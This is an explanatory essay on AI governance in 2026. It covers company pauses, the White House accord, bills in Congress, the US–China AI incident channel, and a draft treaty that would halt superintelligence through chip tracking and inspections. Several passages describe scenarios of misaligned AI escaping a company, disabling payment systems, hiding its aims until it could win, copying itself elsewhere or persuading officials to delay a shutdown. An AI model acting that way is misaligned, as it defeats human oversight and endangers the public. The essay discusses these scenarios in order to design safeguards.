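Anthropic says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Short of that, a company that stops alone may leave the work to less careful competitors. One reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated the dilemma with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when a competitor does, then stopping alone looks like a mistake.

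The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks this kind of argument overlooks a better plan. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a company that stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if its competitors do not follow. The company would risk only part of its lead.

To extend the reader's example, suppose the chance of a good outcome rises to 95% if every company pauses. A company that stops for good needs at least a 57% chance that the others will follow, because the chance of a good outcome is only 60% if they don't. If it can resume after a failed attempt with a 78% chance of a good outcome, it needs only a 12% chance that the others will follow. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much the option to resume matters.

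Irving notes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had really slowed down, and that companies are not used to acting on such evidence. Amodei adds that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

### What the government has done

President Trump and AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is now the government's name for AI in general. Six companies joined the accord, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia attended the meeting. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits,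 external audits and supervision by their boards.

The accord creates no legally binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the accord's terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

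The government had already shown that it could act quickly without a new law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The withdrawal shows that officials can take a model off the market within days, but it is weaker evidence that they could stop a dangerous one, because a company can still run a withdrawn model on its own computers.

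Three proposals in Congress would give the government clearer powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
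| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None had become law by 4 December. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. Democrats have said AI regulation will be a priority for their new majority in Congress, but a bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

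### Which catastrophes the measures could prevent

Most of these measures are meant to prevent harm from a new and very capable model.

| Measure | Could help prevent | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Theft of a model, and AI takeover if the alignment work succeeds | Harm from AI already in use |
| Pause on general release | Cyberattacks and other misuse by the public | A takeover that starts inside the company |
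| Waiting period | A takeoff too fast for people to control | Gradual disempowerment |
| Embedded evaluators | Hidden aims or hidden loyalties in a model | Many small harms across society |
| Government power to block models | Takeover and large-scale misuse | Abuse of power by the government itself |

Holding back releases protects the public from misuse but can leave very few people in control of the most capable AI. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal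 does not make it safe. A misaligned model could still escape, and a few executives would have sole access to capabilities that could help them seize power. Evaluators who answer to several independent bodies would reduce that danger more than a longer pause on releases would.

Officials with the power to block models could also use it to help an ally of the president, if they were free to stop one company's model and approve another's. Amodei's request for a defined procedure addresses this risk, and the June withdrawal shows why such a procedure matters. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, by early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about how it tests models.

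Gradual disempowerment would remain possible even if every company followed all of Amodei's principles. A company could train a well-aligned model, wait 90 days, see it pass every test and then sell it to employers, who would no longer need their staff. The AI Futures Project estimates that the wait would give governments 3.5 to 5 more months before AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Governments would still have to use that time to decide who should own the AI, how to tax it and which decisions people should keep making.

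## The US–China incident channel and proposed treaties

Any American law to slow AI raises the question of what China would do. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. These measures don't limit what AI either country may build. A treaty with such limits would need far more trust between the two governments, or far better ways for them to check on each other.

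### What Trump and Xi agreed

The White House published the terms late on 25 September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next meeting of the dialogue was due by November, and that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Nobody had said which incidents would justify using it, or what the two governments would have to tell each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives a Chinese account that matches the American one on the channel and the November date. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

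The November meeting would be the second by China's count. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry as saying that officials had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September. Most of the detail was left for November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a Chinese state-media account, listed the open questions: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't comply.

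It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. According to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, when a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the first meeting, China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would "advance" the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

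Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. Five days after the meeting, a caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on a Chinese news site, still described the next round as scheduled for November. China's commerce ministry had promptly announced the first meeting of a new US–China Board of Trade, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI suggests that no formal session took place, although officials may have talked privately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

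### Reluctance in Washington and a proposal from London

Trump had become less keen on the idea within a week of Xi's visit. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal on 2 October, alongside the White House Accord with American AI companies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Bessent told CNBC that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

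These positions are compatible with an incident channel, because rivals who intend to keep racing still have reason to avoid a war neither wants. They are hard to reconcile with a treaty that stops the race. Xi can also support cooperation more easily while China is behind, since the country in the lead would lose more from a worldwide slowdown.

Britain wants a wider agreement that would extend incident reporting beyond the US and China. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. But Burnham has proposed principles, and countries can sign a principle such as "human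 control" while disagreeing about what it forbids. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, a compact negotiated during 2027 could also come too late to affect the first superhuman AI researcher.

### What a channel could do in a fast crisis

Suppose AI agents escape from an American company and start disabling Chinese payment systems. Chinese officials can see that the attack comes from American computers, and have a few hours to decide whether the US government ordered it. Through the channel, American officials could explain that the escape was an accident, identify the model and list the computers it was using. The two governments could then disconnect its copies at the same time, so that it could not move from one country to the other.

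Chinese officials would have to believe the explanation. Suppose they initially see a 30% chance that the attack is deliberate, and expect an innocent government to deny it 95% of the time and a guilty one 60% of the time. A denial would then lower their suspicion only to about 21%. If the Americans also sent technical evidence that a guilty government could produce only 10% of the time, suspicion would fall to about 4%. Such evidence might reveal how an American company's best model works. American officials would need to decide in advance how much to share, because they probably couldn't settle it in an afternoon while the payment systems were down.

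*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both countries are vulnerable, but expect mistrust to limit it. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) notes that no public statement says who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular drills would help to build that habit.

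Even a well-staffed channel saves time only after someone notices the problem. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, the agents were active for about three days before staff noticed, so a hotline to Beijing could not have delivered a warning during that time. An AI that hid its aims until it could win would give the two governments even less to discuss.

The channel would be more useful against a takeover if "incident" included discoveries inside a laboratory. In AI 2027, fear of China pushes the committee to keep using Agent-4 despite the evidence against it. If American officials could show Chinese officials that evidence and learn that China's best model had the same problem, both would have a reason to stop. A definition that covers only escapes and attacks would miss this case. But a broad definition would be harder to agree on, since reporting an incident would reveal to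 a rival how advanced a country's models were.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes acting before an incident occurs. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while people would keep access to today's safe AI applications. The halt would last until developers could continue without risking human extinction, misuse by malicious actors or geopolitical instability. The four researchers, all at MIRI, acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

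The natural measure of training scale is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. An inspector cannot see that number from outside a building, but can work out the maximum from the number of chips inside and how long they have been running. A limit on training is therefore, in practice, also a limit on unmonitored chips.

Suppose a treaty banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A country that secretly broke the rule would need this long to complete one run:

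| Hidden chips | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 8 years |
| 10,000 | about 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | about 4 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 days |

This rule would still work if inspectors missed a thousand chips, but not if they missed a hundred thousand. Newer chips are several times faster, so a cheater would have to hide fewer of them.

Better training methods would weaken the limit more. If researchers cut the computing power needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year, the model would need 1/81 as much after four years, and the thousand hidden chips could train it in about five weeks instead of eight years. The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would eventually cover ordinary university research and perhaps gaming computers.

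The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues therefore covers research as well as training. They define research as dangerous if it advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. For example, a method for training one model across hundreds of small, scattered sites might produce nothing dangerous itself, but it would let a violator train a model without the large data centre that inspectors look for.

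Restricting research on algorithms is the weakest part of any such plan, because an idea can be sent in an email and is harder to detect than a data centre, which needs a power line and a cooling system. Scher and colleagues would rely on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. A law would probably stop most companies and universities, because their staff publish, change jobs and talk. It would do less to stop a government laboratory whose staff already work in secret. AI can now do some of this research too, so inspectors who tracked every leading human researcher could still miss the work.

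### How inspectors could find a secret project

Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips there and later check that each one was where its owner said it was. They could also compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared activity.

Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to find out how they are being used, since the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Training usually requires many chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so equipment that limited the connections between groups of chips could leave a data centre able to run existing models but very slow at training large new ones. For permitted training, a company could save copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen part of the run to see whether they got the same result.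 Companies would want to do this without giving inspectors a copy of the model, and engineers would have to make the equipment hard to tamper with.

A secret project also has to avoid detection by satellites, foreign spies and its own disgruntled employees for as long as it runs. If each month carried an independent 10% chance of discovery, a three-year project would have about a 98% chance of being found, a ten-month project about 65%, and a one-month project 10%. More efficient algorithms therefore help a cheater by reducing both the number of chips to hide and how long they must stay hidden.

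Whether a government would take the risk depends on what it expects to gain. Let q be the chance that others catch it in time, G the value of succeeding and L the loss if it is caught. Cheating pays if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

If a country would gain 10 from cheating successfully and lose 5 from getting caught, inspectors need more than a 67% chance of catching it in time in order to deter cheating. If it would lose 40 from getting caught, they need more than a 20% chance.

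This assumes that a government benefits if it cheats successfully. A government that thought its own superintelligence had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and counted that as a loss of 100, would value successful cheating at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −45. It would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. Nuclear weapons are different, because a country that secretly builds a bomb can normally control it. A halt would be easiest to enforce among governments that shared Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger. The government most likely to cheat is one that accepts the danger in general but thinks its own scientists could manage it.

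### The record of a Cold War missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a useful precedent because it bound two rivals who deeply distrusted each other. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side let the other inspect its bases, watch it destroy missiles, and station staff outside one of its missile factories. By the deadline in 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

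The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new missile that violated the treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. Diplomacy and sanctions did not resolve the dispute, and the United States left in August 2019 after giving the required six months' notice. American officials also complained that the treaty had never bound China, which had built many missiles of the banned type.

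For more than twenty years the treaty achieved much of its purpose, which is evidence against the idea that rivals never keep such promises. It worked best while inspectors could count large objects at known places. Unlike a ban on research, training limits backed by a register of chips would resemble that part of the treaty.

The timescale is less encouraging, because five years passed between the public accusation and the American withdrawal. A new missile did not decide the balance of power in that time, but a violator of an AI treaty might need only weeks to train a forbidden model. Members would have to agree in advance how to respond to strong but incomplete evidence of a violation, perhaps starting by cutting off chips and trade. If the violator carried on, they would have to choose between accepting the danger and using sabotage or force, which could start a war between nuclear powers.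 The treaty would be most credible if inspectors could detect preparations early enough for the milder penalties to work.

The rules for leaving the treaty need similar care. Six months' notice is long compared with the three days in which a million chips could complete the forbidden training run. If a country could announce its departure, keep its data centres and start training when the notice ran out, every member would have to prepare to do the same. A stronger rule would require a country to give up or disable its largest groups of chips before leaving. This would make the treaty safer, but great powers would be less willing to sign it because they dislike commitments they cannot reverse.

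### How governments could abuse it

A body that knows the location of every advanced chip and can order data centres to shut down would have great power over the economy. Its two leading members could keep other countries from catching up and justify this as a safety measure. Inspectors could pass trade secrets to companies in their own countries. A ban on research would be the easiest part to abuse, because governments would have to watch scientists to enforce it, and an authoritarian government could call almost any inconvenient work dangerous.

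A treaty that stopped companies but let militaries train any AI systems they wanted would make a coup easier.

Some of these dangers have familiar remedies, such as inspection teams drawn from several countries, courts that can hear appeals, and a vote every few years on whether to continue the treaty. The treaty would still concentrate less power than a single project to build superintelligence. An indefinite halt is harder to justify to those who would lose most from it, such as people who hope that superintelligence will cure them. They could reasonably ask what evidence would end the halt, and nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligence would be safe.

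### Preparing to halt without deciding to

Governments can start on the useful parts of the treaty without accepting all of it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, who also worked on the draft treaty, describe four directions the world could take. The table lists the most obvious weaknesses, and the list is not Barnett and Scher's own.

| Trajectory | What happens | Weakness |
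|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and later agree to use them | Governments have to cooperate before a disaster |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | A few people control the result, and racing leaves less time for alignment |
| Light-Touch | Governments leave most decisions to companies, much as they do today | Nobody can stop a company that makes a mistake |
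| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another's projects by sabotaging them or threatening to | Sabotage could lead to war |

Barnett and Scher think every trajectory except Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk. The Trump–Xi agreement adds an incident channel to the light-touch trajectory. It might also make the sabotage trajectory less dangerous, because each side could ask the other whether it had attacked a failing data centre, though the attacker could lie.

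The AI Futures Project proposes a different order, in which companies pause before governments reach any agreement. Pausing first makes sense if dangerous AI may be only months away. People who doubt that would more readily agree to build the switch first, because building it doesn't commit anyone to using it.

Three parts of the off switch are a hedge like the one in the volcano example, because they require relatively little now and keep a halt possible.

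| Preparation | What governments could start now | Use if no halt ever follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Require makers and owners to register advanced chips and report when they move | Enforcing export controls |
| Building verification | Pay engineers to develop checks on what data centres are doing, and test them | Auditing domestic limits on computing power |
| Preparing to halt | Settle who may order a shutdown, and practise it | Containing an escaped model |

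The main gain from preparing early is time. Suppose it takes two years to build a register of chips, one year to test inspections, and one year to negotiate a treaty, and that each step has to wait for the one before. If frightening evidence appears 18 months before the point of no return, governments that start then will finish two and a half years too late. Governments that already have the register and tested inspections will finish six months early, because they only need to negotiate the treaty.

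Unlike a hedge of this kind, limits on training and research delay useful technology from the day they begin, so their own benefits have to justify the delay.

Chip tracking gets harder the longer governments wait, because chips not registered at the factory are difficult to find later. The United States already wants to know where advanced chips go. In November it tightened restrictions on China's access to them, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These restrictions give Washington a reason to pay for tracking now, and Beijing a reason to see tracking as a weapon. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to develop its own, and was probably "many years behind". A register that covered only American designs would miss a growing share of China's computing power. Including Chinese chips would be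 easier while China still makes relatively few of them, but China is unlikely to agree while the register is used mainly to deny it foreign chips.

The ability to halt also has to work when the AI resists it. An order to shut down data centres would do little against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded officials to wait. Like the incident channel, an off switch offers the most protection against a system that people recognise as dangerous early, but it also gives them a way to stop the system.

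### Would any of this help against gradual disempowerment?

An incident channel would do almost nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, which may never produce an incident. Officials would not use the channel to tell Beijing, for example, that a ministry had replaced its last human economist with AI.

A halt would help to the extent that today's AI is not good enough to replace people almost everywhere, because people companies still needed would keep some power. But Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing AI, and employers could spend decades fitting it into jobs, schools and government offices. The more capable AI is when a halt begins, the less the halt protects people from losing influence to AI. A halt could prevent a takeover, however, if it began at any time before the first system capable of one was built.

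The agreement on military decisions comes closer to the problem because it covers which decisions humans should keep. It does not specify how much a human has to do. An officer working all 24 hours of the first day of the Iran campaign would have had about 86 seconds to approve each of the roughly 1,000 targets that AI helped to generate. A human would have been involved in every strike but would have had little chance to find a mistake. A useful rule would set out how much time, information and authority the human needs.

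Treaties could also ease the competition between countries that drives gradual disempowerment. A partial precedent is the 2021 agreement by more than 130 countries to a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which was meant to reduce what companies could gain by threatening to leave. The United States later secured an exemption for its own multinationals. A similar minimum tax on income from AI would help governments share the proceeds without driving the companies abroad.

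A treaty to keep people in charge of decisions would be much harder to verify than a halt. Inspectors can count chips in a few thousand large data centres, but they cannot monitor every decision in millions of offices to see whether the person in charge is really making it. Governments would have to do most of the checking within their own countries, and each would have to want its citizens to keep their influence.
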